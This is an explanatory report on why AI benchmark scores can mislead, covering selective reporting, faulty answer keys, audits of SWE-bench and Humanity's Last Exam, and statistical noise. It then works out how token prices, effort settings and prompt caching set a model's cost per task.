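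A simple remedy would be for the site to discard the votes from private testing and collect new ones for the released model. The new errors would be unrelated to the selection, so the bias would disappear on average. Singh and colleagues instead recommend that companies not be allowed to withdraw a rating or to test more than a fixed number of versions at once, such as three.

Companies can select benchmarks for launch tables in the same way. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on 30 benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has a standard error of two points. If the company prints only its ten best results, its model will appear to lead by about two points on average. Readers can look for this by checking which benchmarks from the company's previous launch table are missing from the new one.

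Selective reporting distorts claims about returns mainly when the amount of selection changes between releases. If a company reports the best of ten versions every time, the bias stays about the same and mostly cancels out of the gain. The gain is overstated if the company starts testing more versions, and understated if it compares an unselected new score with an old one picked from many.

### How a wrong answer key imitates a plateau

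Saturation is the state of a benchmark whose best scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates models. Readers tend to assume that the ceiling is 100%, but mistakes in the answer key lower it. If a fraction e of the answers is wrong, and a correct response never matches a wrong key, then

measured score = (1 − e) × share of questions the model can answer.

If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The next table shows a hypothetical model that improves by exactly one logit a year on such a test.

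| Year | Questions the model can answer | Measured score | Measured gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.5% | – |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.7% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 0.19 |

The model's progress never slows, but the measured gain shrinks by more than three-quarters. Converting scores to logits normally removes the distortion near the ceiling, but it fails here because it assumes a ceiling of 100%. Anyone who knows the error rate can divide each score by 0.95 before converting.

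SWE-bench Verified had a much lower ceiling than 95%. For the February audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, so a working repair that used any other name would fail.

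If no model could legitimately pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling was 83.6%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown. That is a gain of 0.35 logits against a ceiling of 100%, but about 1.25 against 83.6%. The second figure is too high, since GPT-5.2 passed some of the nearly impossible tasks. Leaked answers were raising the scores while faulty tests were lowering them, and readers cannot separate the two effects using the published percentages alone.

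OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its search for leaks had found fewer and milder cases there. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a parallel review.

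Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which gave the opposite impression to SWE-bench Verified. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. Only 531 tasks remain after removing the 200 that the agents judged broken, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. In others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or found the answer elsewhere. A score higher than the sound tasks alone could produce suggests that something besides skill is contributing.

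Broken tasks may also explain why ten short attempts at each SWE-Bench Pro task barely raised the score in McFadyen and colleagues' study. If about 30% of the sampled tasks were broken, a score near 70% left little room for improvement.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model scored 8% on its new test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, but the tools account for only a small part of the rise.

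The organisers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, which lowered the starting scores. Some of those failures were bad luck, so an equally good model that made different mistakes would have scored higher than the models used as the filter. The first gains on the exam therefore exaggerate the improvement in ability.

The same filter let in faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers had little time to catch them. AI World, summarising a critique by the research organisation FutureHouse, reports that the organisers told reviewers to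 spend no more than five minutes on each explanation.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected wrong answers, while others repaired unclear wording, notation or faulty explanations. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test than on the original. On questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. The ceiling of the original exam is therefore well below 100%, though nobody knows exactly where, and a model at 74.2% may have much less than 25.8 points left to gain.

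The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since published a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that its HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with its scores on the older exam.

| Version | Questions | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Public exam | 2,500 | Revised in spring 2025 to remove errors and easily searched questions |
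| Artificial Analysis' older test | 2,158 | Leaves out every question with an image |
| HLE-Verified | 1,811 settled questions | 668 unchanged and 1,143 revised |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, of which 272 include an image |

A chart that joined scores on the public exam to later scores on HLE-Diamond would make a change in the questions look like a change in the models. Removing faulty questions raises a model's score without making the model better. The equal split between reasoning and knowledge can move the score in either direction, depending on which the model is better at. Artificial Analysis also gives models no tools on HLE-Diamond, so its scores should not be plotted on the same line as Fable 5.2's 74.2%. To connect the two versions, a tester would have to run several models on both, just as the ECI relies on models that have taken more than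 one benchmark.

Removing easy questions, by contrast, lowers scores. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems in the physics test CritPt v2 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the others scores 71% on the full test and 50% on the hard subset. The change leaves more room for better models to score higher, but readers who don't know about it may mistake the lower scores for a decline in ability.

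### How much luck is in a score

Even a flawless test contains only a sample of the questions its authors could have asked. If a model's chance of success is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, has 198 questions. If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for its underlying accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 74% to 86%.

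Suppose a rival scores 83%. Combining the errors of both scores gives the difference a standard error of about 3.9 points. If the models were equally good, a gap of three points or more would still appear more than 40% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap reached nearly eight points. In the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, several rows separated it from the best Claude model by 2.5 points or less. Some of those benchmarks have more than 198 questions, which reduces the uncertainty, but the table doesn't report it.

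This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A tester can do better by counting only the questions that just one of them got right. A three-point gap on 198 questions is six questions. If the rival alone was right on 13 and the first model alone on 7, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, so the lead could still easily be luck. If the counts were 7 and 1, the standard error would fall to about 1.4 points and the evidence for a real difference would be stronger. This method requires each model's results on individual questions, but launch tables give only totals.

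Halving a test's standard error takes four times as many questions. At a score of 80%, a standard error of one percentage point requires 1,600 questions. Running each task several times removes some of the variation between attempts, but it cannot make up for a small number of tasks.

Noise can make gains appear to slow down or speed up when they haven't, though in the long run it favours neither side of the argument about returns. Showing that gains are shrinking requires comparing two gains, and the middle model's error affects both. With three successive models near 80% on a 198-question test, and independent errors, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 6 points followed by one of 2 would not be evidence of a slowdown. Using the same questions for all three models makes the comparison more precise, but few launch tables give any margin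 of error. Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmarks in a review used rigorous methods to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends statistical comparison.

### Auditing the tests

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). Much of the work of fixing them is finding bad questions. Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues look for unusual patterns in models' answers and send only the suspicious questions to experts (*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, 2025). For example, a question that strong models miss and weak models get right probably deserves a second look.

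Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October. It is Epoch AI's initiative to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch's database marks the benchmarks it has reviewed as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Earlier in the year, Epoch had audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, with help from AI. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

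Errors that affect every model about equally change scores much more than rankings. A buyer who wanted only the best model for mathematics could have used the old FrontierMath ranking, but a forecaster who compared an old score with a corrected one would have overestimated progress. Other flaws affect the ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The replacement was a different test, so some of the change may reflect the models' different strengths rather than the removal of copied answers.

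Better models are also making audits cheaper. OpenAI's agents could run the code, inspect the project and examine failed attempts for each suspicious task, and their labels overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of the cases they flagged. The engineers still found more faults, especially tests that let incomplete work pass. In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's benchmarking team discusses how AI can speed up the creation of new tests and why saturation is less alarming than it seems. But a new test can continue an old trend only if someone also runs the older models on it. Epoch did this for selected notable models after correcting FrontierMath, so readers can measure progress across those models using version 2 alone.

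## Turning a price per token into a cost per task

A buyer who trusts two scores still needs to know what it costs to get each of them. Price lists alone don't answer this, because the bill also depends on how many tokens each model uses. The cost per task adds up the charges for every request that the task involves:

cost per task = sum over all requests of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

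The prices in the formula are per token, so $10 per million tokens is entered as $0.00001. The formula uses the full rate for all input, without the discount for cached input.

Suppose a customer sends the same 30,000 tokens of documents and instructions to two invented models in a single request.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $10 / $50 | $5 / $25 |
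| Charge for 30,000 input tokens | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Charge for output | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Cost of the task | $1.30 | $1.65 |

Model B costs half as much per token, but its bill is 27% higher. It would be cheaper only if it wrote fewer than 46,000 tokens.

### Where the tokens come from

If both models return the same 1,000-word answer, nearly all of the difference comes from reasoning. Providers charge for reasoning as output because the model produces it the same way as the visible answer, one token at a time, with a new pass through the network for each. Input is cheaper partly because the model can process many input tokens at once.

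The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also affects the bill. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in several pieces. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary, or one built from a sample with little Polish in it, will split a Polish contract into more tokens. If Model B's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens than Model A's for all text, the example's 30,000 input tokens would become 39,000, and its 60,000 output tokens would become 78,000. The bill would rise from $1.65 to about $2.15, the same as if prices had risen by 30%.

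Agents add a third source of tokens. A model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the scaffold usually sends the whole history again, including the results of earlier steps. Suppose Model A does the same job in ten requests. In each, it writes 2,000 tokens, which are added to the history along with 1,000 tokens of search results or program output. The output is still 20,000 tokens, but the input totals 435,000, and the bill rises from $1.30 to $5.35. Twenty such requests would cost $13.70, more than two and a half times as much as ten, because the later requests include a longer history. Discounts for cached input reduce these repeated charges considerably.

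A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it takes more steps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that, without its introductory discount, this model from Anthropic's mid-range line cost more per task than the larger Claude Opus 4.8. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output per task than its predecessor and took about three times as many steps.

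### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis publishes an average cost per task for the tests in its Intelligence Index. The following figures are all for maximum effort and can be compared only within the same version of the index.

| Index version | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | 63 | $2.34 |
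| | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 62 | $3.14 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 66 | $3.76 |
| 4.3 (9 September) | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $3.26 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | $7.63 |
| 5.0.1 (November) | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 57 | $1.01 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 62 | $4.00 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 65 | $26.54 |

Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although the main prices did not change. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the increase to Fable 5.1 writing about 1.7 times as many output tokens. A lower rate for cached input saved about $1.40 per task, bringing the cost down from about $5.16 to about $3.76. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Fable 5.1, $3.69, and puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about half the cost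 of Opus 5. Artificial Analysis's July figures, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, show a smaller gap between those two models, with Sol at $1.54 per task and Opus 5 at $2.03. Fable 5 cost $2.75, and the three models' scores were within two points of each other.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 make a cleaner comparison because they had the same main prices and the same score, but Astra cost less than half as much per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. At $50 per million tokens, that difference accounts for $2.55 of the $4.37 gap in cost per task. Much of the rest probably comes from the number of steps. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work that the firm also runs, Astra took 24 steps per task and Fable 5.1 took 60. Fewer steps can come with a lower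 score, though. GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 steps on the same test and scored about 45 rating points higher than Astra.

In November, both laboratories cut their flagship's main prices by 20%, but cost per task fell for one model and rose for the other. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 36% less per task than GPT-6 Astra. The price cut alone would have lowered the cost from $6.24 to $4.99, and lower token use and cheaper cached input brought it down further, to about $4. On version 5.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at $4.47 per task on its cheapest setting and up to 2.9 times as much, or about $13, on its most expensive. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, about twice the higher figure, although its score is also about 15 points higher.

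Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same main prices, so the almost sevenfold difference in their bills must come mainly from how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens to complete the index, or about 100 input tokens for every output token. At the full input price, input would make up 95% of the bill. The single-request example, where output makes up most of the cost, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an agent.

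The cost per task also depends heavily on the version of the test. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, then $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.0.1, although its prices did not change. A reader comparing figures from three different months might think the model had become almost four times as expensive.

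Part of such a change can come from how the costs are averaged. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it divided the total cost of the index by the total number of tasks. It now calculates the average cost per task for each test and weights it by the test's share of the index. Suppose one test has 900 short questions that cost 10 cents each and another has 100 long projects that cost $20 each. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives $2.09 per task, while giving each test half the weight gives $10.05, even though the total cost is the same.

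A company's own costs will probably differ from either kind of average. Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task on the index in early September. But DeepLearning.AI's article gives $8.23 per task on CursorBench, a programming test, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives $17.79 on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects with many source files.

### Drawing the cost-performance frontier

A chart with cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis compares many models at once. A logarithmic cost axis, on which each doubling takes up the same distance, keeps the cheaper models from crowding together at the left. The cost-performance frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier, consists of each model that scores higher than every other model that costs the same or less.

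For two neighbouring results on the frontier, dividing the extra cost by the extra score gives the cost of one more point. The table shows this calculation for five results from version 5.0.1, including GPT-6 Astra at low effort, whose cost Artificial Analysis puts at $1.42.

| Model and effort setting | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? | Price of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | $1.01 | 57 | Yes | – |
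| GPT-6 Astra, low | $1.42 | 43 | No | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | $4.00 | 62 | Yes | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | $6.24 | 57 | No | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | $26.54 | 65 | Yes | $7.51 |

Moving from Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra adds five points for an extra $2.99 per task, and moving from Astra to Fable 5.2 adds three points for another $22.54. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a month would pay about $3,000 more for the first move and another $22,500 for the second. Because the scores are rounded, the true gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from two to four points, so each point could cost from about $5.60 to $11.30. Even $5.60 is more than seven times the most a point could cost in the move from Sol to Astra. By this measure, returns on spending diminished steeply at the top of the November price range.

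A full plot would include many more points, including every model's lower effort settings, which would divide these large steps into smaller ones. In September, Artificial Analysis found four laboratories on the frontier, with OpenAI holding most of it. By mid-November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta remained, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

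A model can be on the frontier and still be a poor purchase. In June, the frontier among leading models included GPT-5.5, which scored 55 at $0.99 per task, Opus 4.8, which scored 56 at $1.78, and Fable 5, which scored 60 at $3.25. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 added one point and cost $0.79 more per task, while moving straight from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 added five points at $0.45 each. But Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published the figures, and a frontier used to choose a purchase should include only models on sale.

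The frontier also changes with the kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index but none on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on the coding index. On CursorBench, Fable 5 scored 70.5% and Opus 5 scored 70%, but Fable 5 cost $17.32 per task, compared with $8.23 for Opus 5. That works out to about $18 more per task for each extra point, though the half-point lead may not be real.

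### Choosing a reasoning setting

A model with several effort settings appears on the plot as several points. The price per token is the same at every setting, but the model writes more tokens at the higher ones. Artificial Analysis gives these results for GPT-6 Astra on the current version of the index.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
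| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Each extra point took about 0.9 million more output tokens going from the low setting to medium, but about 14 million going from high to max, where the time per task also more than doubled. The score at the default setting, medium, is 52, not the headline 57.

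Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern in dollars. In early September it scored 65 at the xhigh setting for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76, so the last point added $1.04 per task. Opus 5 at max scored 63 for $2.34. Moving from Opus 5 at max to Fable 5.1 at xhigh would have added only $0.19 per task for each of the two points gained.

The top setting doesn't always give the best score. On version 5.0 of the index, Fable 5.1 scored 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. A one-point difference could easily be noise, but Opus 5's scores in Vals AI's tests, as The Decoder reports them, also rose up to the high setting and then dipped at the two more expensive ones. A setting that costs more and scores no better is not on the cost-performance frontier, so a company should test the cheaper settings on its own work before paying for the top one.

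Effort also affects the choice between models. GPT-6.2 Sol at max effort costs less per task than GPT-6 Astra at low effort and scores 14 points higher. Some of the gap is because Sol is newer, but the comparison shows why a buyer with a fixed budget should compare a small model at high effort with a large one at low effort.

Comparing models at one setting each can exaggerate a difference in cost. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as scoring 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* points out that Astra ran at xhigh and Fable 5.2 at max, and that Fable 5.2's result left out nine of the 122 tasks because a substitute model had answered them. For Fable 5.1, moving from max to xhigh cut the cost on the Intelligence Index by 28%. The same saving for Fable 5.2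 would raise Astra's relative cost on Agents' Last Exam from about 5% to about 7%, so Astra would still be far cheaper unless Fable 5.2's two settings differ much more in cost.

The setting matters more to the ranking on the Intelligence Index. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 62 at xhigh, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2's three-point lead, and the price of $7.51 per point, therefore apply only at max.

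### Discounts, surcharges and subscriptions

Providers commonly offer a batch discount, typically half the listed price, to customers who submit many requests together and can wait up to a day for the results. In the single-request example, this would cut Model A's bill from $1.30 to $0.65. Batching suits jobs such as classifying a million old emails, where no request depends on another. It works poorly for an agent that needs the result of each step before it can take the next, since ten requests could take ten days.

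Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2's fast mode doubles the token price and generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. Fable 5.2 takes about 44 minutes to complete an average index task at max effort and normal speed. Fast mode could cut that to about 18 minutes, at a cost of roughly $53 per task if the rates for cached input also double.

Very long requests can also cost more per token. Mynavi News notes that OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.2 Astra apply only to requests with fewer than 272,000 input tokens. If a provider doubled the input price for a whole request above such a limit, 271,000 input tokens at a standard price of $8 per million would cost $2.17, and 273,000 would cost $4.37. An agent can cross the limit without its owner noticing, because its history grows with every step. The agent in the earlier example starts with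 30,000 tokens and adds 3,000 at each step, so it would cross the limit on its 82nd request. Replacing old history with a summary avoids the surcharge but may lose details the agent needs later.

Subscribers pay a monthly fee for use up to a limit, rather than a price per token. Another task costs them nothing extra until they reach the limit, and then they have to wait, upgrade or buy credits. They reach it sooner with a model that writes more tokens, which is why OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents shorter outputs as a way to get more done within the limits.

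The allowance can follow token prices closely. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the token price of Opus 4.8, it also counted Fable 5 usage against subscribers' limits at twice the Opus rate, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic planned to require separate credits for it two weeks later. It now includes Fable 5.2 in its plans from Pro upwards. Pro cost $20 a month in July, which is less than the price of one average index task with Fable 5.2 at max effort. If the limits allow it, heavy users can therefore get far more from a subscription than the same money would buy at token prices. To compare two subscriptions, a customer can divide each monthly fee by the number of typical tasks the plan allows in a month. A $20 plan that covers 40 tasks costs 50 cents per task if the customer uses the full allowance, but $5 per task for someone who runs only four.

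## Working out what cached input does to the bill

In the ten-request job that cost $5.35, the agent sent 435,000 input tokens, but only 57,000 of them were new. The rest was history the model had already processed. Laboratories charge much less for the repeated part if they can reuse stored results from processing it earlier, a practice known as prompt caching.

### How caching works

As a model reads a request, it calculates intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, which it uses to process later tokens. OpenAI explains that its cache stores these states, not the text itself. When a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can load the stored states and start work at the first new token.

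The beginnings must match because each token's states depend on all the tokens before it. Adding text at the end leaves the earlier states valid, but changing one word changes the states of every token after it. Suppose a scaffold puts the current time at the top of 100,000 tokens of instructions and documents. The time is different in the next request, so the model can reuse almost none of the stored states. If the scaffold puts the time at the end instead, the model can reuse nearly all of them.

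Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompt caching*, lists some less obvious changes that also make cached input unusable. Claude processes tool definitions first, then the general instructions, then the conversation. Editing a tool definition therefore invalidates the whole cache, while switching web search on or off leaves only the cached tool definitions usable. Changing to fast mode or another effort setting partway through a task can also force the model to process the conversation again.

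Caching also shortens the wait for a reply. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes a test in which cached requests produced their first token 7% faster for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% faster for prompts of more than 150,000. According to Anthropic, caching does not change the reply, so it affects a model's cost per task but not its score.

### When a write pays for itself

In a cache write, the provider processes a piece of text and stores the result. Each later reuse of that result is a cache read. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for a write stored for five minutes, and twice the ordinary price for one stored for an hour. On most of its models, a read costs a tenth of the ordinary price.

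Suppose N requests begin with the same text, and processing that text once at the ordinary price costs 1. Without caching, the text costs N in total. With caching, the customer pays for one write at w times the ordinary price and N − 1 reads at r times the price, which makes w + (N − 1)r. Caching is cheaper when

N > (w − r)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28 for a five-minute write (w = 1.25), so the write pays for itself at the second request. For a one-hour write (w = 2), the right-hand side is 2.11, so the write pays for itself at the third.

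Often the customer doesn't know whether a second request will come. A five-minute write adds 0.25 to the cost, and each read saves 0.9, so caching saves money if each write leads to more than 0.28 reads on average. A service that lets people ask questions about their own documents would lose money on caching if only one user in five asked a second question and nobody asked a third.

Cached text expires if no request uses it in time. Anthropic's five-minute limit restarts with each read, at no extra charge. The five minutes are counted from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to reply, the next request has to start within about a minute after the reply ends.

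### Three price lists for Claude Fable

Anthropic has changed the Fable prices twice since June 2026. All prices in the table are per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Five-minute write | One-hour write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $20 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $20 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $40 | $10 | $16 | $0.20 |

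The September cut applied only to reads, which became 75% cheaper. Anthropic's price list, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August, gives the same two write rates for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) correctly describes the cut as applying to information that Claude has already processed. In November, Anthropic lowered every rate by 20%, so a read still costs 2.5% of the ordinary input price, compared with 10% on Fable 5.

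At the new read rate, a five-minute cache write still pays for itself at the second request and a one-hour write at the third. A one-hour write followed by a single read costs 2.025 times the ordinary input price, slightly more than processing the text twice without caching.

### A task with 50 requests

Suppose an agent needs 50 requests to fix a bug. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each request the model writes 1,000 tokens, which are added to the history with 1,000 tokens of program output, so each request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The last one contains 118,000 tokens.

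The agent sends 3.45 million input tokens, of which 118,000 are new and 3,332,000 are repeats. The table assumes five-minute cache writes and no pause long enough for the cache to expire.

| | Tokens | Fable 5, no caching | Fable 5, cached | Fable 5.1, cached | Fable 5.2, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | $1.18 | $1.48 | $1.48 | $1.18 |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | $33.32 | $3.33 | $0.83 | $0.67 |
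| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Total | | $37.00 | $7.31 | $4.81 | $3.85 |

Caching cuts the Fable 5 bill by 80%, far more than either of the later price changes. It also raises output's share of the bill. Output makes up 7% of the bill on Fable 5 without caching and 52% on Fable 5.2 with it, so a customer who wants to reduce the bill further should look first at how much the model writes.

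The September cut reduced the cached bill by 34%. If Anthropic had cut the write rate by 75% instead, the bill would have fallen by only 15%.

### Why long tasks cost so much without caching

If the first request has a tokens and each later one has b more, then n requests contain

n × a + b × n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of n, because the number of requests and their average length both increase. The number of new tokens, a + b(n − 1), grows only in proportion to n. The next table gives the cost of shorter and longer versions of the same task on Fable 5.2.

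| Requests | Total input tokens | New input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 million | 68,000 | $9.80 | $1.89 |
| 50 | 3.45 million | 118,000 | $29.60 | $3.85 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | 218,000 | $99.20 | $8.52 |

Going from 50 requests to 100 multiplies the uncached bill by 3.4 and the cached bill by 2.2. The total cost of cache reads also grows with the square of the number of requests, but each read is so cheap that they take much longer to make up most of the bill. In this task, each request on Fable 5 costs 7.5 cents for new input and output. Cache reads add another 7.5 cents per request once the history reaches 75,000 tokens, around the 30th request. On Fable 5.1 and 5.2, cache reads don't match the cost of new input and output until the history reaches 300,000 tokens, after more than 140 requests.

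Cheap reads also give an agent less financial reason to summarise its history. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 replaces 100,000 tokens of cached history with a 10,000-token summary. Writing the summary costs 40 cents, storing it costs 10 cents, and reading the old history one last time costs 2 cents. Each later request then saves 1.8 cents in reads, so the summary takes nearly 30 requests to pay for itself. At Fable 5's rates, it would take about eight. The agent may still need to summarise to stay within the model's maximum input length.

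Interruptions cost much more. If the agent waits six minutes for a program to finish just before its last request, the cache expires and the model has to process all 118,000 tokens again. On Fable 5.2, this adds $1.14, or 30%, to the bill. Storing everything for an hour from the start would have added 71 cents. One-hour storage is therefore cheaper if the customer expects one such wait after the history passes about 72,000 tokens, while five-minute storage is cheaper if the agent never stops for long.

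### Anthropic's estimate of the savings

Anthropic's September launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, estimated that cheaper cache reads would make typical work about 25% cheaper than on Fable 5, and highly agentic work up to about 45% cheaper. Anthropic based both figures on four weeks of actual use in August 2026, at the default effort setting and with per-token billing. The 25% figure covers Fable use across Claude Enterprise, Claude Code and direct access by programmers. The 45% figure covers work with long histories and heavy tool use, where cache reads made up most of the cost.

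Only the read rate changed, so the saving is 75% of the share of the bill that went on reads. Anthropic's figures therefore imply that reads made up a third of the cost of typical work and 60% of the cost of highly agentic work. In the 50-request task, the share is 46%, which gives the 34% saving. By the same rule, a company that spent a tenth of its Fable 5 bill on reads would have saved 7.5%.

The estimate applies two sets of prices to the same token counts. Customers used those tokens before Fable 5.1 was on sale, so the estimate can't account for differences in how much the new model writes. If Fable 5.1 wrote 1.7 times as much in the 50-request task, as it did in Artificial Analysis's tests at maximum effort, each reply would have 1,700 tokens, which would also make the history longer. The cached bill on Fable 5.1 would then be $7.19 instead of $4.81, nearly eliminating the saving compared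 with $7.31 on Fable 5. A customer at a lower effort setting might see a smaller increase in output.

### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI uses a similar scheme for its recent models, but it stores cached input for longer and charges more for reads. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same main prices, so they are easy to compare.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How caching starts | The customer switches it on, except in Anthropic's managed agents | On by default |
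| Shorter storage | 5 minutes, at 1.25 times the input price | At least 30 minutes, at 1.25 times the input price |
| Longer storage | 1 hour, at 2 times the input price | At least 12 hours, at 2.5 times the input price |
| Price of a read | 2.5% of the input price ($0.20) | 5% of the input price ($0.40) |
| Shortest text it will store | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

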